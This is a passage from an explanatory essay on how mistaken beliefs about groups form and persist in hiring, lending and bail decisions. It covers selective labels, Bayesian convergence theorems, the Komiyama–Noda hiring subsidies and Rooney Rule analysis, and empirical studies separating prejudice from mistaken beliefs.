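Recent work on selective labels is about keeping software fair over many rounds of decisions. A common test of fairness compares the share of qualified applicants accepted in each group. Among accepted applicants, that share is 100% by definition, so a lender who looks only at past borrowers will find no gap, however unfair its decisions are. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) address this problem by filling in the missing outcomes with predictions.

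The predictions can introduce errors of their own. Suppose a lender rejects 20% of As and 60% of Bs, and the software's estimate of the share of rejected people who would have repaid is 10 percentage points too high in both groups. The estimated overall repayment rate is then 2 points too high for As and 6 points too high for Bs, so the measured gap is off by 4 points even though the software is equally wrong about both groups.

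The researchers' algorithm, SELLF, limits this error by accepting some people whom a stricter lender would refuse. In a simulated lending market, it reduced the gap between groups in qualified people's chances of getting a loan to 0.05 or less. Algorithms that measured fairness only among borrowers left a gap of at least 0.30. SELLF earned about 23% less than the algorithm that only maximised the lender's reward. In a simulation of school admissions, no algorithm reduced the gap in exam pass rates below 0.12. SELLF's guarantee holds only if everyone it might reject had some chance of acceptance in the past, which a strict cutoff rules out.

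Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, give an example of software that makes severe errors because it repeatedly retrains only on the people it accepts. Every applicant would repay. One type makes up 10% of applicants and the other 90%, and the model can only learn how much better the first type is than the second. If it starts with a slight preference for the first type, it accepts only them. They all repay, which strengthens the preference, and the model keeps rejecting the other 90%. The model is deliberately rigid, since a more flexible one could have concluded that everyone repays. The population never changes, so selective labels, meaning outcomes seen only for accepted applicants, are enough on their own to cause the error.

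Valdrighi and colleagues address the missing outcomes of rejected applicants by considering the worst case within a plausible range for each one's chance of repaying. If similar accepted applicants usually repay, the range is narrow and high. In a lending simulation, the average range narrowed from the full span of 0 to 1 to between 0.16 and 0.24, and the resulting model performed almost as well as one trained on every applicant's outcome. The method requires an estimate of how quickly repayment rates change as applicants become less alike, and a lender with a strict cutoff cannot get this from accepted applicants. In one version, the researchers estimated it by accepting a few applicants at random.

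*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines how much a researcher can infer about the best available trade-off between fairness and accuracy when some outcomes are missing.

The word "data" covers several different things in these cases, and collecting more of the wrong kind can leave a gap unchanged or widen it:

| Source of the gap | Symptom | Does more data help? | Remedy that fits |
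|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken belief about a group | Scores are sound, but people treat the groups differently at the same score | Yes, if the data separate the groups and the person trusts them | Representative outcomes or predictions for each group |
| Mismeasured outcome | Scores predict the record well and the real outcome badly | No, if the measure stays the same | A better measure, or outside knowledge of its errors |
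| Human decision used as the outcome | Scores reproduce past acceptance rates | No | Predict the outcome itself, allowing for selective labels |
| Selective labels | Scores fit past hires or borrowers but not all applicants, and may favour the group that faced a higher bar | Only if it includes people who would normally be rejected | Some random acceptances, reweighting or worst-case ranges |
| Feedback from patrols | Records pile up wherever officers already go | No, more of the same records can make it worse | Adjust records for how often officers visit |
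| Less precise information | Scores are right on average but miss more capable people in the lower-average group | More people: little. More about each person: yes | Better information about that group |

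## When beliefs converge to the truth

More data would correct some of the mistaken beliefs described so far and leave others unchanged. Between the 1940s and the 1960s, mathematicians worked out much of what determines whether more data will correct a mistaken belief.

### Two theorems about learning

In 1949, Joseph Doob proved that ideal reasoners almost always learn the truth if they see enough data. Doob only outlined the argument, and *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a complete proof. Suppose a manager's prior for group B's average rating has a mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 5. If the true average is drawn at random from this prior, and the manager then sees the ratings of one B worker after another, the manager's posterior will, with probability 1, concentrate ever more closely around the true average.

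The proof combines two facts. First, an ideal reasoner's estimate has no predictable drift. A manager who expects to think better of group B next month should think better of it already, so today's estimate equals the average of the estimates the manager might hold tomorrow. Under mild conditions, a sequence of estimates with this property must approach a fixed value. Second, a manager who sees an endless run of ratings learns how often each rating occurs, and can work out the true average from this if different averages produce different patterns of ratings. The estimate therefore approaches the true average.

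The theorem's weakness is that "probability 1" means probability 1 under the manager's own prior. If the manager is certain that the average is 65, the theorem guarantees success only when the average really is 65. Miller replies that a sensible prior leaves few exceptions. If the prior gives some weight to every possible average, the averages at which learning fails have a total length of zero on the number line. The theorem alone can't rule out failure at a particular average, such as 68, but in the hiring example the updating formula can, because the weight on the data approaches 1 whatever the true average is.

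Exceptions to convergence are a more serious problem in models with infinitely many unknown quantities, as when a manager has to learn the entire shape of a distribution. Researchers concentrated on those models from the 1970s onwards, and *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) reports little major progress since then on the general theory of models with finitely many unknowns.

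David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a related theorem in 1962 about two people who have different priors and see the same data. If neither rules out anything that the other considers possible, both can be certain that their predictions will converge as they see more data. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, describes such people as rational and "not too opinionated". *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that the condition is also close to necessary.

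QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. A sceptic initially expects 11% heads and an optimist 89%. After 600 simulated flips, 64.3% of them heads, the sceptic expects 63.5% and the optimist 64.7%. They still disagree about finer questions, such as whether the coin's true rate is above 64%, and the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23.

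Two managers can agree and still be wrong. If both start out certain that group B averages 65, neither will ever learn that the average is 68.

### Four conditions

Both theorems take for granted things that a manager may not have. In simple models like the hiring example, a manager's belief about the difference between two groups will converge to the true gap if:

1. the manager's prior allows the truth
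2. the data bear on the difference between the groups
3. the manager has the right model of how the data arose
4. outcomes keep arriving from both groups.

### A prior that allows the truth

With enough data, people can come to believe a truth they first thought very unlikely, but not one they gave zero probability. Suppose two groups perform equally well, but a manager is almost certain that group A outperforms group B by 10 points and gives equality a one-in-a-million chance. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points, the manager will typically think equality is as likely as not after seeing ratings from about 55 people per group, and will typically be 99% sure of it after about 75 per group.

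If a person's prior rules out the truth, their beliefs end up concentrated on the remaining values that fit the data best. If several fit equally well, the person may never settle on one. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) cite a 1966 result by the statistician Robert Berk on this in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*.

Suppose a manager is sure that group B averages either 60 or 70, when it really averages 65. Every rating above 65 favours 70 and every rating below 65 favours 60, so luck determines which is ahead. After 100 ratings, there is about a 65% chance that the manager will be more than 99% sure of one of these two wrong answers. With more ratings, the manager will typically be even surer, but will keep switching between 60 and 70.

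### Data that bear on the difference

Doob's theorem requires that different truths produce different data. Group-blind predictions don't meet this requirement, because a pooled average of 70 is consistent with a gap of any size between the groups.

Suppose one manager believes in a 10-point gap and another believes in none, and both see only group-blind predictions. Both will learn to forecast these predictions well, so their forecasts will converge, as Blackwell and Dubins describe. But they may never agree about the gap, and both can cite years of successful forecasts. Acemoglu and colleagues stress the difference between agreeing on forecasts and agreeing on the underlying fact, because decisions usually depend on the fact rather than on the next piece of data.

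### The right model of the data

A manager who misunderstands where the data came from can become confident of a wrong number. In the earlier example, the firm hired only the Bs who interviewed very well. If the manager treats those hires as typical applicants, his estimate will converge to 74 instead of 68. If the firm instead hires at random but supervisors mark every B down by 10 points, and the manager doesn't know this, his estimate will converge to 58. Berk's result applies to both cases because the manager assigns zero probability to the process that produced the ratings.

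A mistaken model can also keep a manager's decisions from settling. A manager who assumes that the selected workers she hires from group B are typical of the group may think better of the group and lower the hiring bar. The next hires may then disappoint her, and she may raise the bar again. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study learners who have wrong models and whose actions affect the data they learn from, and note that these actions do not always converge.

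Acemoglu and colleagues show that people's beliefs can also continue to differ when they are merely unsure what the data mean. They compare this to a search for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors who find radioactive residue at three sites will suspect a programme, but if they find residue everywhere in the country, they will start to doubt their instruments.

Their main example can be adapted to two managers, Ana and Tom, who read the same reports on how B hires are doing. Each report is either favourable or unfavourable, and the managers want to know whether the two groups are equally good. Ana initially thinks there is a one-third chance that they are, and Tom thinks there is a two-thirds chance. Ana thinks the reports are right about 70% of the time, and Tom thinks 75%. Each also allows a 1% chance that the reports could have any accuracy, in which case the managers could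 learn nothing about the groups from them.

| Favourable reports in the long run | Ana's final probability that the groups are equal | Tom's final probability |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1/3 | nearly 1 |
| 70% | nearly 1 | 2/3 |
| 60% | 1/3 | 2/3 |

If 70% of the reports are favourable, Ana sees what she expected and concludes that the groups are equal. Tom expected 75% or 25%, and because 70% matches neither, he eventually decides that the reports are worthless and returns to his initial belief. In every case the two managers' beliefs end up at least about a third apart, although they read the same reports, updated correctly and began with similar views of how reliable the reports were. At the start, each manager is almost certain that they will learn the truth and that the other will not.

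This disagreement takes a long time to appear. If 70% of reports are favourable, Tom will need to read about 1,500 of them before he thinks there is an even chance that they are worthless. Until then he mostly attributes the shortfall to chance, and both managers move towards believing that the groups are equal. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that beliefs can stay close for long periods like this before they diverge. They also find that lasting disagreement can arise when people consider large errors in their assumptions fairly plausible, but not when the probability they give to errors falls very quickly as the errors get larger. These results undermine the idea that shared experience must eventually produce agreement, but they probably explain little of what happens within one manager's career.

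### How fast errors fade

A manager can meet all four conditions and still learn too slowly for it to matter. Suppose the manager sees outcomes for m people in each group. By the updating formula, the share of the initial error that remains is, on average,

σ² / (σ² + mτ²)

where σ is again the spread of individual outcomes and τ the manager's initial uncertainty about each group's average. Half of the error has gone when mτ² equals σ², so after σ²/τ² people per group. If σ is 10, the numbers of people needed per group are:

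| Share of the error gone | General formula | Open-minded manager (τ = 5) | Confident manager (τ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | σ²/τ² | 4 | 100 |
| 90% | 9σ²/τ² | 36 | 900 |
| 99% | 99σ²/τ² | 396 | 9,900 |

The confident manager treats the initial opinion as if it rested on observations of 100 people. If this manager hires two B workers a year, they will need 50 years to remove half of the error about group B. The open-minded manager will need two years at the same hiring rate.

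The groups may also contribute different amounts of data. In the hiring example, the open-minded manager starts by believing in a gap of 10 points when the true gap is 4. After seeing 36 people from each group, the manager will on average believe in a gap of 4.6 points. If the manager instead sees 36 As and only four Bs, the estimates will average 72.3 for As and 66.5 for Bs, a gap of 5.8. Most of the remaining error is in the estimate for Bs, the group the manager has hired less often.

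These figures are averages, and luck matters most when there are few outcomes. After four B hires, the open-minded manager's estimate for group B will typically be off from the average by 2.5 points in either direction, depending on the sample. If the manager can choose whether to keep hiring from the group, they may stop after an unlucky early sample.

### Optimal learners who stop too soon

A manager who cares about the future has a reason to keep experimenting after a bad start, but may still never learn the truth. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) studied a shop that doesn't know how many customers will buy at each of two prices. The shop learns from each customer's decision, but only about the price it is charging. He showed that even a shop following the best long-run plan may settle on the worse price forever.

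Suppose a shop earns an average of $5 per customer at its usual price and is considering charging $10. If demand is strong, 60% of customers will buy at $10, and the shop will earn an average of $6 per customer. If demand is weak, 40% will buy, and it will earn $4. The shop initially thinks the two cases are equally likely. Each refusal at $10 cuts the odds it gives to strong demand by a third, and each sale raises them by half.

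Suppose the shop values profit from each customer 1% less than profit from the one before. Its best plan is then to charge $10 until refusals outnumber sales by six. At that point it puts the chance of strong demand at only 8%, and the likely loss from another trial outweighs the value of what it could learn. But if demand is strong, the shop has a 9% chance of reaching this point through bad luck. It will then go back to the old price and lose, on average, a dollar on each later customer.

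| Fall in value from one customer's profit to the next | Refusals minus sales when the shop gives up | Chance of giving up if demand is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Cares only about the current customer | 1 | 67% |
| 1% | 6 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 11 | 1% |

Patience reduces the risk of a permanent mistake but doesn't remove it. This doesn't contradict Doob, since the shop's belief stays at 8% only because it gets no new data about the higher price. Acemoglu and colleagues mention a parallel in game theory, where players can keep different beliefs, even superstitions, about moves that nobody makes.

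Employers in Lepage's model learn only from their own hires and face the same choice as the shop. Sharing their records might seem to avoid the problem, because a bad start at one firm would then matter little.

### Firms that share everything they learn

Komiyama and Noda test this idea in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*. In their model, N firms take turns hiring one worker each. Every firm sees the characteristics and performance of all the workers earlier firms hired. A fixed number of majority and minority candidates apply to each firm.

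In the simplest version, each candidate has one recorded characteristic, such as a test score x, and

skill = θx + random error

Here θ is how much a one-point increase in the score adds to skill. It is the same for both groups, but firms don't know this. They estimate θ separately for each group, because a test score or reference letter might mean something different for people from different backgrounds. Each firm then hires the candidate with the highest estimated skill. No firm has a reason to experiment, because only later firms would benefit from what it learned.

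Komiyama and Noda use *regret* to measure the skill lost through hiring mistakes. The regret from each hire is the predicted skill of the best candidate minus that of the person hired, with both predictions based on the true θ. Total regret is the sum over all N hires. If it grows in proportion to √N, then 100 times as many hires produce only 10 times as much regret, so the average regret per hire falls to a tenth. If it grows in proportion to N, the average never falls.

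When each firm has one candidate from each group, expected regret grows no faster than about √N, ignoring factors that grow very slowly. Firms may underrate the minority after a few unlucky hires, but sometimes the majority candidate scores so poorly that a firm hires the minority candidate anyway. As these hires add data, the estimate for the minority recovers.

How often this happens depends on how much candidates differ. If scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the chance that a firm hires the minority candidate is at least

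[1 − Φ(μ/σ)]²

whatever the firm currently believes, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With μ/σ equal to 1, this minimum is about 1 in 40. With μ/σ equal to 3, so that candidates are much more alike, it is about 1 in 550,000. More varied candidates therefore correct a low estimate sooner. (One sentence in the paper has the direction of μ/σ reversed, but the formula and the proof leave no doubt.)

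The result changes when majority candidates greatly outnumber minority candidates. Suppose each firm has one minority candidate and more than log₂N majority candidates, which is about 10 for a thousand hires and 20 for a million. There is then a lasting risk that, after the initial hires, no firm ever hires from the minority again. This requires two things to happen together:

- The first few minority hires do badly enough that firms' estimate of θ for the group is close to zero. Even an excellent score then adds little to a minority candidate's estimated skill.
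- Every firm has at least one majority candidate with an above-average score. With 20 majority candidates, the chance that all of them are below average is (1/2)²⁰, or less than one in a million, so this may not happen even once in a million hires.

The probability of permanent exclusion may fall as the number of hires, N, grows, but only very slowly. Komiyama and Noda prove a lower bound that falls roughly in proportion to 1/log N, so it only halves between a thousand hires and a million. Under exclusion, regret grows in proportion to N. With 20 majority candidates and one minority candidate for each hire, the minority candidate is the best about once in every 21 hires, and firms miss that person every time.

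Komiyama and Noda describe log₂N as a small imbalance. For a million hires it is only about 20, but that ratio makes the minority group one in 21 applicants, which is already quite a small minority. Exclusion can also happen in less lopsided pools, because the threshold is a sufficient condition and not a necessary one. In simulations with 1,000 hires and two minority candidates per firm, exclusion was rare with two majority candidates and became more common as their number rose to 10, 30 and 100.

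Exclusion can occur even when firms share data. In Komiyama and Noda's model, where they do, a few disappointing minority workers can put off every firm at once, whereas in Lepage's market some employers have good early experiences with group B and continue to hire from it. Komiyama and Noda assume that firms learn nothing about the minority from majority hires. If firms expected a test score to mean roughly the same thing in both groups, they would correct some of the error using the majority's results, and exclusion would be less likely. The model also treats skill as fixed, and Komiyama and Noda expect the harm to be greater if exclusion discourages minority workers from training.

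### Paying firms to learn

Komiyama and Noda propose a subsidy to make up for firms' lack of interest in experimenting. For each candidate, the government uses the shared data to calculate a range of plausible skill. It offers the firm the difference between the top of that range and the firm's own estimate. This gives firms a reason to choose the candidate with the highest plausible skill, a rule known as the *upper confidence bound*.

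Suppose firms estimate a minority candidate's skill at 48, but it could plausibly be as high as 56. They estimate the best majority candidate's skill at 52, and at most 53 because they know more about the majority. Without a subsidy, firms hire the majority candidate. A subsidy equal to the gap between the estimate and the top of the range adds 8 for the minority candidate and 1 for the majority candidate. The two are then worth 56 and 53 to firms, which hire the minority candidate. If later results confirm that such candidates average 48, the top of the range might fall to 50, and firms will go back to hiring the majority candidate. If the results are better than expected, firms will start to hire such candidates without the subsidy.

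This policy keeps expected regret to about √N however unbalanced the pool is, which is the best possible rate for this kind of problem. It does not require the groups to be equally skilled. The total subsidy also grows roughly as √N. The payment for each hire shrinks as data accumulate but never reaches zero, so the government has to run the scheme forever.

Under their *hybrid mechanism*, the government pays the subsidy only while the uncertainty about a candidate is large compared with the ordinary variation between candidates. After that, better-than-average minority candidates can win jobs often enough without it to keep producing data. Regret still grows at about √N, but the total subsidy hardly rises with the number of hires. The government has to choose the cutoff, and one that ends the payments sooner allows more hiring mistakes.

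In 4,000 simulated markets with 1,000 hires each, the hybrid mechanism never led to permanent exclusion. Requiring the first firms to hire from both groups in proportion to their size also reduced exclusion, but only after at least 50 such hires. The hybrid mechanism cost less than paying for even 20 of them. This comparison uses a cheaper form of subsidy that pays just enough to change the firm's decision. In the example above, the government would pay 4 for the minority candidate instead of 8. To set this amount, the government would need to know the characteristics of the candidates each firm rejected, which Komiyama and Noda consider hard in practice.

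### Guaranteeing an interview

The *Rooney Rule*, which the US National Football League introduced for senior staff, requires an employer to interview at least one minority candidate but leaves the employer free to hire anyone. To study it, Komiyama and Noda add a second stage to their model. Each firm interviews two candidates, learns something new about both, and hires one.

Without the rule, firms may interview only majority candidates, and the minority can again face permanent exclusion. For a million hires, the proof now applies at 25 majority candidates instead of 20. With the rule, a minority candidate whom firms underrate can still do unusually well in the interview and get the job, which gives firms the data they lacked. Firms then gradually stop underestimating the minority, though this is slow if interviews reveal little.

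The Rooney Rule causes a loss even when firms know both groups perfectly. Suppose a firm has 10 majority candidates and two minority candidates, all drawn from the same distribution of skill. The two most promising candidates both belong to the majority 68% of the time. In those cases, the firm has to replace one of them in the interviews with a minority candidate who looks weaker on paper. This loss never disappears, so total regret grows in proportion to N. In the simulations, a permanent Rooney Rule produced more regret than no policy, although it greatly reduced exclusion when interviews were informative.

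When Komiyama and Noda ended the Rooney Rule after 100 hires, they found less regret and fairer hiring. By then firms had enough data to judge minority candidates properly, and they could again interview whomever they liked. But in a laboratory experiment they cite, by Dianat, Echenique and Yariv, the benefits of affirmative action soon faded if it ended before people's beliefs had changed. A Rooney Rule with a fixed end date could therefore stop too early. The hybrid mechanism addresses this by tying the end of the subsidy to how much firms have learned.

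## How mistaken group beliefs can be detected and corrected

A policy that lasts until beliefs have changed needs a way to measure those beliefs. Hiring records alone aren't enough, because dislike of a group, accurate beliefs and mistaken beliefs can all lead to the same decisions. Bohren and colleagues call this an identification problem and examine three ways to solve it: varying the information people get, asking them what they believe, and giving them accurate information.

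### Why a mistaken belief looks like dislike

In an example adapted from Bohren and colleagues, managers estimate an applicant's performance by giving a test score a weight of 0.8 and the group's believed average a weight of 0.2. They believe that group A averages 50 and hire any A whose estimate is at least 60, so an A needs a score of 62.5. A B needs 67.5. Group B really averages 45, and at least three kinds of manager would set this higher requirement:

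| Manager | Bar for Bs | Believed average for Bs | Extra score a B needs on one test | Extra score on the average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes Bs, thinks the groups are equal | 64 | 50 | 5 | 4.1 |
| Dislikes Bs a little less, has the average right | 63 | 45 | 5 | 3.2 |
| No dislike, badly underrates Bs | 60 | 30 | 5 | 0.5 |

Researchers often try to separate these explanations with an outcome test, which compares decisions with how people perform. Here, Bs who only just get hired perform at 63 on average, while As who only just get hired perform at 60. This difference rules out a manager with accurate beliefs and no dislike. But a researcher who assumes that beliefs are accurate will always conclude that the manager has a bar of 63 for Bs, which is true only of the manager in the middle row. That conclusion slightly understates the first manager's dislike and attributes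 dislike to the last manager, who has none.

Studies of discrimination commonly assume that beliefs about groups are accurate. In the review by Bohren and colleagues described earlier, 49 papers tested whether taste or belief caused discrimination, but fewer than 7% of all the papers reviewed tested whether the beliefs were wrong. Some of the discrimination that published studies attribute to prejudice may therefore come from mistaken beliefs.

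Varying how much information managers see can help separate belief from dislike, as the last column of the table shows. When managers see more tests, they rely less on what they believe about the group, so the part of the gap due to belief shrinks and the part due to dislike remains. The extra tests have to be of the same kind, such as five customer reviews instead of one. Adding exam results to a school record would not work, because a manager may think exams are more informative for one group than for the other. Even with the right kind of test, this method can't show whether the belief is accurate, or whether it concerns the group's average, its spread or the reliability of its test scores.

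### Asking employers what they believe

Bohren and colleagues tried the other two methods in an online experiment. They paid 589 people in the US and India to answer 50 maths questions. Another 577 people acted as employers. Each employer saw the profiles of 20 workers and stated the most they would pay to hire each one. The profiles gave gender, age, country and details such as a favourite film. An employer earned one cent for each of a hired worker's correct answers, so gaps in wages can be roughly compared with gaps in correct answers.

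| Comparison | Gap in wage offers (cents) | Gap in correct answers | Gap employers believed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men minus women | 1.05 | 3.32 | 1.89 |
| Indians minus Americans | 2.14 | −0.65 | 2.72 |
| Younger minus older workers | 0.54 | 0.37 | 1.84 |

Employers offered Indian workers more than Americans, although Americans did slightly better, if anything. The employers' beliefs account for the whole difference in offers, because they expected Indians to get 2.72 more answers right. An outcome test leaves out these beliefs, so its result would wrongly suggest a taste for Indian workers. The test is also misleading about gender. Men outscored women by 3.32 answers but received only 1.05 cents more, which looks like prejudice against men worth 2.27 cents. But employers had underestimated the gap in scores, and accounting for their actual beliefs reduces the unexplained part to 0.84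 cents.

In all three comparisons, wage offers differed by less than beliefs did. This could reflect three separate tastes, but employers who didn't want to risk overpaying would produce the same pattern. Employers also stated their beliefs after setting wages, so they might have chosen beliefs to justify their offers. But half of them had a large financial incentive to be accurate, and their answers were nearly identical to the others'.

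The employers then learned each group's real average and made offers to ten more workers. The advantage for Indians halved, from 2.14 cents to 1.07. The gap between men and women grew from 1.05 to 1.69, although this change is less certain statistically. Each moved towards the real difference between the groups' averages, as the updating formula predicts.

Bohren and colleagues see this as a test for hidden animus, since someone who uses beliefs as an excuse for dislike can be expected to ignore the facts. But people may also ignore figures they don't trust, so a failure to respond isn't proof of dislike. In this experiment, Indians kept half their advantage after employers learned that the two nationalities performed about equally. Nobody asked the employers for their beliefs again, so it is unclear whether they doubted the figures or had another reason.

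### How treatment changes as a person builds a record

When researchers can't ask people what they believe, they may be able to track how treatment changes over time. *The Dynamics of Discrimination* (Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg, 2019) did this on Mathematics Stack Exchange, where users post questions and answers and vote on each other's posts. Votes add to a user's reputation score, which is shown beside everything they post.

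They wrote 280 original questions and posted half from new accounts and half from accounts with a reputation of at least 100, which put them in the top quarter of users. They randomly gave each account a male or female name. The established accounts got new names only after they had earned their reputations, so the records under male and female names were equally good.

Questions from new accounts earned an average of 7.5 reputation points under male names and 4.7 under female names. For established accounts the order reversed, with 3.9 points for men and 7.0 for women.

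This reversal can happen if some voters underrate women and others know this. Suppose early voters approve a man's question if its quality is at least 60, but a woman's only if it is at least 70. A later voter who knows about this double standard and thinks men and women are equally able will conclude that a woman with the same reputation as a man is probably better than he is. A constant dislike of women would not produce the reversal, because it would still count against women with good records. Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg prove that if everyone has accurate beliefs and knows that everyone else does, a good record can shrink the gap but never reverse it.

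The experiment also included 140 answers posted from new accounts. Voters can judge an answer by whether it is correct, while whether a question is interesting is a matter of opinion. Votes on answers did not differ significantly between men's and women's accounts. This supports the belief explanation, since beliefs about a group matter less when quality is easy to see, whereas dislike of the group would affect votes on answers too.

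Each combination of gender and reputation had only about 70 questions, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain. The model also assumes that a taste is constant. Voters who particularly enjoyed seeing women succeed at mathematics could produce a reversal without any mistaken belief. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt the common argument that the success of a group's most prominent members shows there is no discrimination. Those members may be getting credit for having passed a harder test. The later advantage doesn't make up for the earlier harm, because women still receive worse evaluations than men who have done work of the same quality.

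### Bail judges and defendants at the margin

Judges are unlikely to take part in games that measure their beliefs, but courts record what happens to the people they release. Comparing the average rearrest rates of released black and white defendants can mislead. Suppose a judge releases any defendant with a rearrest risk below 30%. If most of the white defendants have a risk of 10% and most of the black defendants have a risk of 25%, the released black defendants will have a higher rearrest rate, although the judge applied the same threshold to everyone. Researchers need to compare the black and white defendants whom judges only just decided to release.

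Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018), in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, compared black and white defendants at the margin of release in Miami and Philadelphia, where cases are assigned to judges almost at random. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of every 100 white defendants, and 12 of them are rearrested, while a more lenient judge releases 70, and 16 are rearrested. The ten extra releases add four rearrests, so the rearrest rate at the margin is 40%. If going from 60 to 70 releases adds only two rearrests among black defendants, their rate at the margin is 20%. The last black defendants released are then less likely to be rearrested than the last white ones, which suggests that judges hold black defendants to a stricter standard.

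In the real data, among defendants at the margin, white defendants were 22 to 23 percentage points more likely to be rearrested than black defendants. Simple averages had suggested, if anything, bias against white defendants.

This result rules out accurate beliefs as the only cause, but it could reflect either dislike or mistaken beliefs. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang give three reasons to suspect mistaken beliefs:

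- Black judges showed the same bias as white judges, which most theories of racial dislike would not predict.
- Black defendants are overrepresented among the small number of people with a very high predicted risk, especially for violent crime, so judges may exaggerate the risk of the whole group. Hispanic defendants are not overrepresented in this way, and judges showed no bias against them.
- The bias was largest among inexperienced part-time judges, who probably relied most on rough impressions.

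They call this evidence suggestive, which seems right, since none of it measures a judge's beliefs.

Arnold, Dobbie and Yang later narrowed their definition of bias after a critique by Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy. They had defined a biased judge as one who sees less benefit in releasing a black defendant than in releasing an otherwise identical white defendant. But the white and black defendants at the margin may differ in other ways. Suppose a judge accepts a higher risk for drug charges than for assault, whatever the defendant's race. If the white defendants at the margin mostly face drug charges and the black defendants mostly face assault charges, the test will find a gap. *Correction Appendix to "Racial Bias in Bail Decisions"* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2020) therefore defines bias as a difference between defendants at the margin. The original estimates hardly changed when the researchers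 accounted for recorded differences in charges and criminal history, so this problem probably doesn't explain most of the result.

A test at the margin cannot show how much of the overall gap in release rates is unjustified, and it misses discrimination based on accurate beliefs. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) measured the gap in release rates between white and black defendants who would behave the same way if released. Nobody can observe how people in jail would have behaved if released, so they estimated the gap in two steps.

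The first step is to estimate how many defendants in each group would misbehave if judges released everyone. If judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of white defendants see misconduct rates of 15%, 18% and 21% among those they release, the trend points to 24% for a judge who releases everyone. The second step is to apply this figure to each judge. Of 1,000 white defendants, 240 would misbehave and 760 would not. A judge who releases 700 of them, 105 of whom misbehave, releases 44% of those who would misbehave and 78% of those who would behave. Repeating the calculation for black defendants makes it possible to compare the judge's release rates for black and white defendants who would behave the same way.

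In New York City, judges released white defendants at a rate 6.8 percentage points higher than black defendants. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, the gap was 4.2 points, and 87% of judges contributed to it. A further model attributed the 4.2 points partly to racial bias, which again includes mistaken stereotypes, and partly to statistical discrimination. The estimates assume that the trend across judges continues up to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone.

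Strict judges and judges who saw relatively few black defendants had larger gaps. This fits the idea that people who rarely see a group succeed are slow to correct a low opinion of it. But newly appointed judges had smaller gaps than the rest, which doesn't fit that idea and contrasts with the finding about inexperience in Miami and Philadelphia. The two studies measure different things, so their results may not conflict, but they don't support the simple explanation that judges correct mistaken beliefs as they gain experience.

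### Measuring a person's bias with a machine

These methods need many decision makers with similar cases. A firm that wants to check only a few recruiters could ask a panel of senior staff to review some applicants carefully, but this is expensive, and the panel may not review the same applicants as the recruiters did. In *Using Machine Bias to Measure Human Bias*, Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2024) propose using a well-known defect of machine learning. A model trained on a person's decisions tends to pick up that person's bias.

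The method trains a model to imitate a recruiter, then examines the model's decisions on the applicants the panel reviewed. If the model rejects 30% of the qualified women and 10% of the qualified men, the recruiter probably makes similar mistakes. Training can also add bias, so the method first adjusts the model until its errors in copying the recruiter are equal across groups. Any bias that remains should come from the recruiter. In tests with several types of data and bias, the method did at least as well as the alternatives.

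Dong and colleagues warn against using the recruiters' majority view in place of the panel. If all the recruiters share a stereotype, the majority view will reflect it. The panel could share it too, although more time and discussion should help. The method measures unequal errors but not their cause, so a firm would still have to find out whether a biased recruiter held a mistaken belief about one group, disliked it, or had more trouble judging its members.

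### When telling people the facts may fail

If the cause is a mistaken belief, the simplest remedy is to tell people the truth, as in the maths experiment. Bohren and colleagues point out several problems with doing this outside a laboratory. One is that earlier discrimination can distort the data. They cite research showing that police officers reduce the recorded speeds of white drivers more often than those of minority drivers, so the records would mislead people about how the groups drive. In baseball, minority pitchers expect unfair calls from umpires and change how they pitch, which lowers their measured performance.

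True information can also do harm. A manager who learns that a gap is 4 points, not 10, should treat the groups more equally. But someone who had hardly thought about the gap may start to use it in decisions because the information drew their attention to it. Bohren and colleagues call for field tests of this kind of intervention.

### Exposure by rule

Another approach is to give people experience with a group when they would not have chosen it. Indian law has reserved a share of village council leaderships for women since the 1990s, and some states choose the villages at random. *Powerful Women* (2009), by Lori Beaman and colleagues, used this random selection to study whether having a woman leader changed villagers' opinions.

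In villages that had never had a seat reserved for women, people rated hypothetical women leaders as less effective than men with identical records. This difference disappeared among men who had lived under a woman leader. Their stated preference for male leaders did not change, so the policy seems to have corrected a belief without changing a taste. Women's views changed little, partly because they had been less biased and followed local politics less. Villagers also rated their own first woman leader poorly, but not their second, so the policy might have looked like a failure after a single term. After two consecutive terms with a reserved seat, women were more likely to run for unreserved seats and win them.

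In the US, federal contractors have had to follow affirmative action rules when hiring. *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Conrad Miller, 2017) compares workplaces before and after they became contractors. Five years after the rules first applied, the black share of employees was 0.8 percentage points higher on average, and it kept growing at a similar pace after a workplace stopped being a contractor. This is good evidence that a temporary rule can have a lasting effect, but weaker evidence about employers' beliefs. Miller argues that the effect lasts partly because the rules led employers to invest in better ways of screening applicants, which would remain useful whatever employers thought of either group.

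The gains were much less durable in the laboratory experiment by Dianat, Echenique and Yariv. A subsidy for hiring workers from a disadvantaged group almost eliminated discrimination while it lasted, but discrimination mostly returned afterwards. Longer subsidies had somewhat more lasting effects. Participants' beliefs changed slowly, so most of the subsidies ended too early. The real employers had years to adjust and could change how they recruited, which may explain why their gains lasted longer.

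### Rules that use a machine's beliefs

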